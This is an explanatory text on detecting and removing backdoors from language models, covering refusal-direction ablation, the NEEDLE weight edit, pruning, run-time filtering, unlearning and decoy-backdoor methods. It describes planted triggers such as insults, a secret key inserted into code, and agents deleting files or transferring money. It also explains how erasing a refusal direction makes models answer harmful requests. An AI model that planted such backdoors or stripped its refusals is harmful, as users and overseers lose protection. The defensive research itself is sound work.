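At each token and each layer, the activations form a list of a few thousand numbers. Such a list is a vector, and a vector with only two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper. A direction is an arrow of length 1. The projection of a vector *x* onto a direction *b*, written *b* · *x*, measures how far *x* extends along *b*. The calculation is the same as for the product of two gradients in data attribution. For *x* = (2, 1) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8), it gives

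*b* · *x* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

Subtracting that much of *b* from *x* leaves nothing along *b*:

*x* − (*b* · *x*)*b* = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The projection of the new vector onto *b* is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this arithmetic to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for every layer and several positions in the text, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on other prompts. They tested 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction at every layer made the models stop refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example,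 one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A developer can make the same change permanent by editing the weights. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the model's running total, and that output is a weighted sum of the columns of a weight matrix. If no column has a component along a direction, the sum has none either. So the developer can remove that component once from every column that writes to the residual stream, instead of erasing the direction from the activations each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues proved that the two operations give identical results. Most of the edited models' scores in general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the margin of error, but all the models did worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods.

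Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had a similar effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026).

### From a trigger to a direction

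*Backdoor Attribution* (2025) describes a "backdoor vector", a direction built from the attention heads that contribute most to a backdoor. Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the planted behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a weight edit called NEEDLE. The defender needs the model's weights and must know the trigger and where it goes in a prompt, but does not need a clean model or the poisoned data.

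The defender first takes 100 ordinary prompts and makes a triggered copy of each. The model answers all 200, and the defender averages the activations over the words of the answers, separately for the triggered prompts (μᵗ) and the ordinary ones (μᵒ). The difference is δ = μᵗ − μᵒ. The next step removes any part of δ that merely points the same way as the ordinary average:

δ − (μᵒ · δ / ‖μᵒ‖²) μᵒ

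Here ‖μᵒ‖ is the length of μᵒ. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the backdoor direction *b*. The defender does this separately for each layer.

When Kim and colleagues estimated *b* from only the last token of the prompt, removing it from a backdoored Gemma model left the attack success rate at 100%. When they averaged over all the words of the answer instead, the rate was 5.5%. This suggests that *b* describes what the model does after the trigger more than how it recognises the trigger. The words that *b* makes more likely also support this. For a backdoor that produced an insult, they included "stupid" and "idiots", although for some backdoors they also included fragments of the trigger.

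### Why plain removal weakens refusal

Removing *b* from every column would edit the weights without further training, but it can also weaken refusal. In the Gemma model with the insult backdoor, it raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer by 14 percentage points, because *b* overlaps with the directions that control refusal.

For example, a weight column *w* = (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto a refusal direction *r* = (1, 0). Plain removal of the same backdoor direction *b* = (0.6, 0.8) turns the column into (0.8, −0.6), as calculated above, so its contribution to refusal falls from 2 to 0.8.

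To prevent this, NEEDLE first estimates the refusal directions. The defender collects 100 answers in which the model refused a harmful request and 100 in which it complied. The difference between their averages gives the main refusal direction. Singular value decomposition then finds the three directions that account for most of the remaining variation between the pairs. These four directions are the columns of a matrix *R*, and all their combinations make up the refusal subspace.

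The edit then uses only the part of *b* that lies outside this subspace:

*u* = (*I* − *RR*ᵀ)*b*

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

*I* is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and *RR*ᵀ*b* is the part of *b* inside the refusal subspace. Each entry of *b*ᵀ*W* is the projection of one column of the weight matrix *W* onto *b*.

In the two-dimensional example, the part of *b* along *r* is (0.6, 0), which leaves *u* = (0, 0.8) and ‖*u*‖² = 0.64. The column's projection onto *b* is 2, so the edit gives

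*w*′ = (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (2, −1.5)

The projection onto *b* is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, so the column no longer adds anything along the backdoor direction. Its projection onto *r* is still 2.

The protection requires a bigger change to the weights. Plain removal moved the column by a distance of 2, and the protected edit moved it by 2.5. In general, if *c* is the overlap between *b* and the refusal subspace, the protected change is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as large as the plain one. This factor is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 2 at 0.86. If *b* lay entirely inside the subspace, *u* would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

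Kim and colleagues found that the insult backdoor's overlap with the main refusal direction was only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, but with all four directions it was 0.40 and 0.59. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04 in models of this size. A backdoor that put a secret key into code had overlaps below 0.2, and one that made the model refuse ordinary requests reached 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen.

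They also checked that the three extra directions affect refusal. They erased directions at one middle layer of Gemma while it responded to harmful requests that it normally refused. Refusals fell from 95.3% to 48.4% without the main direction, to 26.6% without the other three, and to 18.0% without all four. Erasing random directions by the same amount left refusals at 56 to 92%. These results don't contradict Arditi and colleagues, who erased their single direction at every layer.

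### Correcting each layer in turn

Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so refusal can still drift even though each edit protects it. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order, from 12 to 34. After each edit, the defender runs the partly edited model on harmful and harmless prompts and measures how far the four refusal projections have moved from their original values. A second, smaller change to that layer's MLP weights then cancels as much of the drift as possible without writing along *b*. The defender finds this change by ridge regression, a formula that fits the measurements while keeping the weight changes small, so no training steps are needed.

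The different parts of the method had these effects on the insult backdoor in Gemma:

| Version of the edit | Attack success rate | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of *b* | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protecting four directions, no correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions instead of one. The correction accounts for less than one percentage point, which is six or seven answers out of 749 and could be due to chance.

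Editing layers 1 to 34 removed the backdoor completely and cut the rise in harmful answers to 2.1 points. But the model lost about 4% of its general ability, compared with 0.2% for the default range of layers.

### How well did it work?

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights. They planted three behaviours with two triggers each, which made six backdoors per model. Before the edit, each backdoor worked on at least 97.5% of triggered prompts. Afterwards the attack success rates for the two triggers were:

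| Planted behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with a fixed insult | 3.0% and 0.5% | 2.0% and 1.0% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.0% and 6.5% | 11.5% and 15.5% |
| Putting a secret key into code | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Average | 1.67%, from 99.5% | 5.0%, from 99.1% |

These averages were lower than those of the four short training runs in the same comparison. General ability fell by 0.48% on Gemma and 0.72% on Qwen, relative to the backdoored model. Next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts also changed much less than they did after the training runs.

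The zero success rates are not quite conclusive. Each comes from 200 triggered prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence. The code test also counted a success only when the answer contained the exact planted key, so an answer with a slightly different key would have counted as repaired.

Planted refusals were the hardest to remove because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusal. The researchers had to estimate *b* differently for these backdoors, because the difference between refusals and normal answers would largely have been refusal in general. They used the same ordinary answer in both averages and changed only whether the trigger came before it. Removing these backdoors could also make a model considerably less safe. In the Gemma model where the planted refusal disappeared completely, harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 15.9%.

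After NEEDLE's edit, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.7 on Qwen. The fall on Qwen came from one model, whose rate dropped from 57.0% to 28.5%. In the other five, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points. These changes are measured against the backdoored models, some of which were already unsafe. One Gemma model with the insult backdoor gave harmful answers to 47.5% of harmful requests before the edit and 53.4% after it. NEEDLE is designed to preserve the refusals a poisoned model still has, so a developer who wants to restore the original model's safety would need another method.

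### Larger models and full fine-tuning

In the main tests, Kim and colleagues planted the backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Their additions could change a matrix's output along at most eight directions. A backdoor learned this way might be unusually easy to cancel, so full fine-tuning is a harder test, since it can change every weight in any direction.

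| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Attack success rate, before and after | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | LoRA | 100%, then 0.5% | None |
| Gemma 3 4B | Full fine-tuning | 100%, then 5.0% | +1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | Full fine-tuning | 100%, then 2.0% | +2.5 points |

General ability stayed the same or rose slightly in all three. The results are good evidence that the single direction is not just a product of LoRA, and some evidence that the edit works on a larger model. But all three tests used the insult backdoor with the same trigger, which was among the easier ones in the main experiments. A fifth of the training examples were poisoned, and half were in some of the main experiments. A backdoor learned from a tiny share of the data might be less concentrated.

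### Pruning

Pruning switches off parts of a model, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers, instead of cancelling a direction. *SafeSeek* showed that removing well under 1% of the neurons can stop some backdoors, but it used examples containing the trigger to choose which neurons to remove.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, a method that is meant to work without the real trigger. It was tested on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender first searches for any short string that makes the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. The defender then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string, picks out the roughly 0.1% of neurons that change most, and multiplies their weights by a small factor. Across five models and four attacks, the attacks' average success rate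 fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

The strings found in the search were mostly gibberish and had little to do with the planted triggers. They may have been jailbreaks, like those that similar searches found in *ToxScreen*. The repair still cut the planted triggers' average success rate to 2.5%. This suggests that a defender who knows the feared behaviour can sometimes use a substitute for the trigger. But the tests gave the method some help, because the search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know how often it works.

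The models lost much of their general ability when the factor was close to zero, and the backdoors started working again when it was well above 0.1.

Pruning without any triggered examples has done much worse. In *ToxScreen*, removing half of a model's attention heads or MLP layers cut the success rate of backdoors that produce a negative tone from 46% to about 26%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 58% to about 44%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models lost about 42% of their score above chance, close to the 43% drop in the backdoors' success rate. Pruning worked somewhat better on backdoors that suppress refusals, whose success rate fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, with a similar loss on the exam.

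The best way to prune a model without knowing the trigger may depend on the kind of trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove. One based on gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two others worked better when it was a writing style. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use.

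Even with the trigger, a developer can easily choose the wrong parts to edit. Antoun and colleagues ranked internal features of a Gaperon model by gradient attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. Three features in a late layer ranked near the top on 68 to 92% of prompts. A late-layer feature can rank highly because it helps produce the backdoor's French output, even if switching the feature off doesn't stop the backdoor. A developer should therefore test the effect of removing each part before relying on such a ranking.

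### Acting while the model runs

A defender can also leave the weights alone and intervene as the model writes. CleanGen, which checks the suspect model's tokens against a second, reference model, computes a suspicion score for each one:

*s* = *P*(token, suspect model) / *P*(token, reference model)

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen uses the reference model's choice instead. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested their method against five attacks and found that it reduced success rates from between 20% and 77% to between 0% and 3%. Answer quality barely changed, whereas plain pruning cut scores on the same quality test by between a third and two thirds.

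Running the reference model alongside the suspect model made generation take 1.3 times as long on average. The suspect model writes four tokens at a time, and the reference model checks them all in one pass. Checking every token separately took 1.85 times as long as generating without the defence. Checking 20 at once was slower still, because a single suspicious token means discarding everything after it.

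The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, and Li and colleagues found that it can also have its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. If both models learned from the same poisoned web pages, comparing them could miss the poison. The method's performance also varies. In the comparison with DeCNIP, attacks still had an average success rate of 37.9% against CleanGen.

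One of the five attacks made a model favour a fast-food brand, and CleanGen eliminated it, but that brand is an unlikely word in most answers. Suppose the shopping assistant gives Brand A a probability of 90% where a clean model gives it 22%. The score is 90/22, or about 4.1, which is below the threshold of 20, so CleanGen would let the recommendation through. Since no probability can exceed 100%, a word can score 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 5% or less. CleanGen would therefore rarely catch the assistant promoting a decent router that a clean model often recommends.

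Activation steering is the other main way to intervene at run time. An operator subtracts a backdoor direction from the activations at every token. Doing this throughout the model has the same effect as the plain weight edit. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose a version that contrasts the model's activations in more benign and more poisoned settings, and needs neither a second model nor a safety dataset.

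An operator can adjust steering or turn it off without changing the weights, which is useful when nobody is sure how strong the correction should be. But like other patches outside the weights, steering works only while the software applies it.

### Knowing the trigger is not always enough

Because NEEDLE needs the trigger, Kim and colleagues suggest combining it with a method that finds triggers, such as Microsoft's scanner. But the scanner often recovers only part of a trigger, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether an edit based on part of a trigger removes the whole backdoor.

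The retailer knows that mentioning a home office makes its assistant recommend Brand A, so it could collect 100 router questions that mention a home office and 100 that don't. But the two sets of answers would differ in more than the brand, because answers about home offices also discuss video calls, thick walls and where to put the router. The difference between the averages would include all of this, and removing it could make the assistant worse at answering questions about home offices. NEEDLE's tests didn't have this problem because their triggers were short strings unrelated to the request.

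An always-on preference for Brand A has no trigger, so the retailer can't compare prompts with and without one. It could instead compare answers that recommend Brand A with answers that recommend other brands. This might give a direction for Brand A itself, but erasing that direction could stop the assistant from recommending Brand A at all, even to customers for whom it is the best choice. The retailer wants to lower the rate, say from 90% to 22%, and the right target depends on how often a clean model would recommend Brand A.

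One direction could plausibly capture a broad tendency. Refusal is a broad behaviour that models learn in ordinary post-training, and a single direction was enough to switch it off in 13 models. But a model usually either refuses or doesn't, whereas a slant can be a small shift in many different word choices. The attack that Kim and colleagues call "sentiment steering" planted the fixed insult, which is very different from a mild bias. Across the layers they edited in Gemma, its signal was 100 to 10,000 times as strong as that of the planted refusals, which were harder to remove. A mild preference would probably produce a weak signal, as the planted refusals did.

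Kim and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning finished chat models, so their results also don't show whether the edit would work on a backdoor planted during pretraining. The German backdoor in the Gaperon models would be a difficult test, because triggered answers would differ from ordinary ones mostly in being in German rather than French or English. The developer could protect the directions for ordinary German the way NEEDLE protects refusal, but if those directions contained nearly all of *b*, *u* would be close to zero and the edit would need very large changes to the weights.

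## Can a short additional training run remove it?

Instead of editing the weights by formula, a developer can train the model a little more to remove the backdoor. Ordinary post-training seems to remove a planted behaviour mainly when the training data happens to contradict it. A targeted run can include such data deliberately, but how well the developer can choose it depends on what they know. Knowing the trigger helps most, followed by having the poisoned examples. Without either, the developer has to use an indirect method.

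### With the trigger

The most direct method is to insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers anyway. The loss on each example is

L = −log P(normal answer | prompt with the trigger)

These examples contain the trigger, so *t* = 1 in the simplified model of a backdoor, where the log-odds of the planted behaviour are *a* + *bt*. The slope of the loss is then about *p*, the probability of the planted behaviour, for both *a* and *b*. Training therefore reduces *b*, the trigger's own effect, which clean examples without the trigger can't do.

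Kim and colleagues tested a short additional training run on the same six backdoors per model that they used to test NEEDLE, their weight edit. They inserted the trigger into 100 general instructions and trained each model on them for five passes. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 29.4% on Gemma and 29.6% on Qwen, but results varied widely between backdoors. The rate fell to 1% or less for the fixed insult and the planted refusals, while it remained at 84 to 91.5% for the backdoor that put a secret key into code.

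The choice of training prompts probably explains the failure. The code backdoor had two conditions, the trigger and a request for code, and the researchers had taught the models to answer other triggered prompts normally. Both *p* and the slope were therefore already close to zero on general instructions containing the trigger. This is like the retailer trying to remove its assistant's Brand A backdoor by training it on questions about desks and lamps for a home office. NEEDLE did better on the code backdoor, but Kim and colleagues had given it coding prompts. A fairer comparison would also have included coding requests with the trigger in the training run.

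The run also had unpredictable side effects. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell by 21 percentage points in one of the six Gemma models and rose by 19 in another, with the other four in between. Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of variation to the attack and the fine-tuning data. A developer could add examples of proper refusals to the training set, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

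### With the poisoned examples

Suppose the developer doesn't know the trigger but has traced the behaviour to a set of training examples. The simplest form of unlearning, called gradient ascent, reverses training on those examples while continuing it on clean ones:

L = L(clean examples) − L(poisoned examples)

Lowering this total means raising the loss on the poisoned answers. That loss has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the total by making the model worse. The objective also specifies which answer is wrong but not which is right.

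Suppose a classifier sorts news into four topics and has a backdoor that makes it answer "sports". Given a triggered article about world affairs, it assigns 90% to sports, 6% to business, 2% to science and 2% to world affairs. A step of gradient ascent lowers the score for sports and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the score for business rises three times as much as the score for world affairs, the correct topic. The trigger may then produce "business" instead. The attack success rate, if it counts only "sports" answers, would be zero even though the trigger still controlled the output.

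*Delta-Influence* (2024) cites Pawelczyk and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) on the difficulty of unlearning when some of the manipulated data is unknown. Schoepf and Foster warned in *Potion* (2024) that even retraining can fail in that situation, because the poison left in the data plants the trigger again. Whether it fails depends on how much poison is left, since retraining worked in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with some still in the data.

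Later work only partly addresses the 2024 conclusion. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for defenders who have found only some of the poisoned data. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. But *MUBox* (2025), which compared unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack, even though it assumed that the defender had identified the poisoned data.

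Two studies from 2026 report better results on text. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, don't need the original training data. Their detector examines prompts as they arrive and flags those whose activations lie far from the clean average or change unusually between layers. On average it missed 6.3% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The defender then trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the flagged prompts:

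L = −λ₁ KL(copy, original) + λ₂ L(clean examples)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between forgetting and keeping. On a set of film reviews, the method cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 5.8% in four models with up to 3 billion weights.

However, that test couldn't reveal a shifted trigger, because the reviews had only two labels, positive and negative. If a backdoor makes the model label a negative review positive, the only other answer is the correct one. A chatbot could instead switch to a different wrong answer. The method also works only after somebody has used the trigger, because it relies on flagging prompts that contain it.

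Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, avoid the shifting problem by telling the model what to do instead. They look for clusters of suspicious training examples, infer the trigger from them, and insert it into clean text. The model then has to treat each text *x* and its triggered copy *x*ᵗ alike:

L = L(clean) + [KL(*p*, *p*ᵗ) + KL(*p*ᵗ, *p*)] + 0.1 × [1 − cos(*h*, *h*ᵗ)] + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

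Here *p* and *p*ᵗ are the model's probabilities for the two versions, *h* and *h*ᵗ are its activations, and the last term keeps the weights θ near their starting values θ₀. If *p* and *p*ᵗ are equal, the trigger has no effect on the output, so it can't now be causing a different wrong answer.

The main measure is the gap in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and one retrained on clean data. This is a stricter test than attack success because it counts every wrong answer. The method had a smaller gap than the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one favourable case, the gap was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the alternative. But in another of those 30 combinations, the repaired Mistral model got only 46.8% of triggered news articles right, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model and 45.9% for the best alternative.

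Chapagain and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they did not measure how accurately the first step found the poison. The principle should also apply to chatbots, since a developer can compare a model's next-token probabilities with and without a trigger. The approach does not help against a behaviour that is always active.

### With neither

The simplest option for a developer who knows nothing about the backdoor is to fine-tune on clean prompts and answers. Three other methods try to improve on this by adding something that should affect backdoors in general.

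CROW penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring layers, on the theory that triggers cause them. Its objective is roughly

L = L(clean) + α × average of [1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₊₁)]

where *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l* and α sets the strength of the penalty. CROW also disturbs the input slightly during training, so that the model learns to stay consistent under small changes.

BEEAR looks for a change to the model's activations that brings out bad behaviour, then trains the model to answer safely while that change is in place. The change stands in for the unknown trigger, but the developer still has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

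To use BD-VAX, the defender fine-tunes pairs of copies of a model, one clean and one with an invented backdoor, and compares their weights to see which parts the backdoor tends to change. The defender then suppresses those parts in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on clean data to repair the damage. In their comparison, Kim and colleagues trained six pairs and selected 35% of the channels in the MLP blocks.

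They tested clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX, but not BEEAR. The table also includes training with the known trigger. Each figure for a behaviour is the average attack success rate over two triggers:

| Model and planted behaviour | Clean fine-tuning | Known trigger | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma, refusal | 100.0% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 84.0% |
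| Gemma, key in code | 96.5% | 87.8% | 1.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma, average | 69.3% | 29.4% | 5.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, insult | 1.8% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen, refusal | 95.8% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| Qwen, key in code | 98.8% | 87.8% | 91.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen, average | 65.4% | 29.6% | 63.3% | 27.8% |

The averages depend heavily on which backdoors the researchers chose. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the insult in three of the four models that had it, but had almost no effect on the other behaviours. If Kim and colleagues had tested only insults, clean fine-tuning would have looked like a good defence.

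The training data may explain this. The training set for the insult had 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples. The sets for the other behaviours were larger and included many examples of when not to misbehave, such as harmful requests that contained the trigger and got an ordinary refusal. Such examples tie a behaviour more tightly to its conditions, as ordinary router questions do for the assistant's bias, so training on clean prompts that don't meet those conditions has less effect on it. Before any repair, the accidental trigger rate was 2 to 4.5% for the insult and at most 0.5% for the code backdoor, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

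CROW's 5% on Gemma came with damage to the models. They lost 14.8% of their general ability on average, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by 19.8 percentage points. On Qwen, CROW reduced ability by only 4.5% but left most of the backdoors working. This suggests that CROW disrupted Gemma's backdoors as part of broader damage to the models. BD-VAX slightly raised average ability on both models, but its success rates ranged from 0% to 96.5%.

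The clean and known-trigger runs were also very short. Each made five passes over a hundred examples in batches of eight, which is about 60 training steps, whereas planting the refusals took 750. More data might have helped, particularly if it had covered coding. The comparison is good evidence that these small runs are unreliable, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning can work at its best.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

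A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant their own backdoor and then train the model to ignore the trigger they chose. If the model stores different backdoors in similar ways, this training might also remove the attacker's.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger and colleagues tested whether this carry-over happens in six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used eight backdoors, each triggered by a different sequence of three rare words. Two of the backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. The researchers planted them by continuing pretraining for 50 steps, except for Gaperon's language backdoors, which date from its original pretraining.

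They then tried to remove one backdoor at a time. In each run, 1% of the training passages contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the passage's normal continuation. After 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, the targeted backdoor was usually gone. A control run on clean text alone left the backdoors in the 8-billion-weight Llama model intact, so any effect on the other backdoors came from training on the trigger.

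In that model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the case of the text also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors hardly affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors themselves stayed close to 100% when the researchers targeted a different kind of backdoor. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one language backdoor removed the other, and removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another planted during pretraining, where retraining is most expensive.

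To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations at every attention head and MLP, using prompts with the trigger of the backdoor they were watching. They then compared two removals:

distance = Σ |*d*ₗ(removing another backdoor) − *d*ₗ(removing this one)|

Here *d*ₗ is the average change at part *l* of the model. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, this distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.93. A backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then failed quickly. The correlation probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because it counts successive steps of the same run as separate observations. A defender couldn't compute the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

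A bigger concern is that the triggers share the same form, so training a model to ignore three odd words in the middle of a sentence could teach it to ignore any three odd words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. This is weak evidence either way, because the pair they chose had not shown strong carry-over to begin with.

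*Backdoor Collapse* turns the idea into a two-stage defence. The defender first plants two backdoors that produce a fixed, harmless answer, adding a loss term that makes their last-layer activations more similar. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the same answer. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to respond normally to prompts containing the two planted triggers, which should also remove the unknown backdoor.

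This cut the average attack success rate from 95–99% to 4.4% for backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Clean fine-tuning left the average at about 90% on Llama and Qwen and 41% on Mistral, where the rate again varied widely by trigger, from 1.6% for a one-word trigger to 100% for a paragraph-length one.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, don't plant a backdoor at all. They teach the suspect model a set of ordinary science questions, then make it unlearn them. Plain gradient ascent removed the backdoors but raised the model's perplexity on children's stories from under 6 to between 9 and 11. Their preferred method instead turns the activations for the science questions to point in the opposite direction:

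L = L(clean) + [1 − cos(*h*, −*h*₀)]

where *h*₀ is the activation before unlearning begins. Attack success fell from at least 93% to 1% or less in three models, and perplexity rose by 11 to 25%.

This is the lowest success rate reported for any of these methods, but several things make it hard to interpret. The comparison has no run that only fine-tunes on the clean data, so it is unclear whether learning and unlearning science questions caused the low rate. The text describes versions of Llama and Qwen with about 1 billion weights, while the results table lists versions with 7 or 8 billion. The detection step also uses a clean reference model, though Rachapudi and colleagues present the method as not needing one.

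Their tests of rival methods are still a useful check. The method from *Backdoor Collapse* left attack success at 13 to 27%, compared with 4.4% in its own paper, and BEEAR left it at 30 to 33%. The tasks differed (one study used film review classification and the other used trivia questions), and researchers often get better results with their own method than with a competitor's. A developer should expect results closer to the retest figures than to the original ones.

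### Which real backdoors do the tests resemble?

Fixed words or phrases triggered most of the backdoors in these experiments, and most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. Kim and colleagues poisoned a large share of the training data and acknowledge that their tests don't cover behaviours that arise by accident or backdoors designed to resist removal.

Each fine-tuning defence in the comparison also continued training the same LoRA adapter that held the backdoor. A defender with access to the separate adapter could have deleted it and immediately recovered the clean model. But someone who downloads a poisoned model usually gets a single set of weights with the adapter already merged in, so they have to search all of the weights for the backdoor.

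The tests are most relevant to altered checkpoints, because an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result can use as much poison as they like, and may well use LoRA. Even here, the code backdoor is probably a better guide to a real attack than the insult. An attacker would want a behaviour that appears only when it is useful, which is the kind clean fine-tuning failed to remove.

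Researchers have tested poison in pretraining data less directly. Only Bouger and colleagues studied backdoors planted during a model's original pretraining, and those backdoors made the model switch languages openly. Their results are encouraging for a developer who knows the trigger, and mildly encouraging for one who doesn't. However, the proposed defence of planting decoys and then removing them would reduce the model's performance. Planting the eight backdoors cut one small Qwen model's MMLU score from 60.3% to 54.0%, and a control run on clean text did not restore it.

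None of the 2026 removal studies tested a mild preference like the assistant's bias towards Brand A, and in the earlier tests CROW had little effect on slants triggered by a topic. Since the retailer knows the trigger, the natural method to try is training the assistant on router questions that mention a home office. As with a weight edit, the goal is for the assistant to recommend Brand A as often as a clean model would, so some of the training answers would still have to recommend it.

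## How can anyone tell that it is gone, and what if they cannot?

After repairing its assistant, the retailer asks it 200 router questions that mention a home office and finds no bias towards Brand A. The repair may have erased the link between home offices and Brand A, or only suppressed it, so that a little more training would bring the bias back. It may also have replaced the bias with another fault, such as refusing to recommend any router to people who work from home. The attack success rate can be close to zero in all three cases, because it measures only how often the planted answer appears.

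### One fault in place of another

A repair can block one exact sentence while the trigger still works. *Backdoor Attribution*, the study that introduced the backdoor vector, planted a fixed refusal in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and counted an attack as successful only when that sentence appeared word for word. A 2026 reproduction instead used a language model to classify every answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. Switching off 32 of Llama's attention heads cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 65% when only the exact sentence counted, but the rate was still about 99% when all refusals counted. Many answers were the same apology with a word or two changed.

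The reproduction also measured how much normal behaviour came back:

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share expected without the trigger)

Subtracting the backdoor vector from Llama's activations gave 30.5% good answers, which is 54% below the expected 65.6%. The shortfall had been 100% before the repair, so the repair was 46% effective, whereas exact matching had suggested 95%. On Qwen, switching from exact matching to this measure lowered the estimated effectiveness from 75% to 28%. The choice of measure also changed which repair looked best. Exact matching favoured subtracting the vector at Llama's layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were a shortened version of the planted refusal, which exact matching missed. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

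Most of these refusals look more like the original backdoor with different wording than a new fault. The behavioural rate can't separate the two, since a wrong answer counts against the repair whether it comes from the trigger or from general damage to the model. Switching off heads did cause general damage, as Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts got worse with only two heads off, while the backdoor still worked 99% of the time.

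Huang and colleagues found that a trigger planted in an agent can survive but set off a different harmful action. They planted backdoors in Qwen3 8B that made it take actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. They then planted a second backdoor, as a defender might do before unlearning it. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the most common outcome was "rerouting", in which the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. A tester who checked only for the original action would have passed these models. Unlearning the second backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

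A tester should compare the model's whole answer to a prompt containing the trigger with its whole answer to the same prompt without it. The tester should also try ordinary prompts and harmful requests, because a repair can damage behaviour unrelated to the trigger. Plain removal of the backdoor direction, for example, damaged the model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Suppressed behaviours can return

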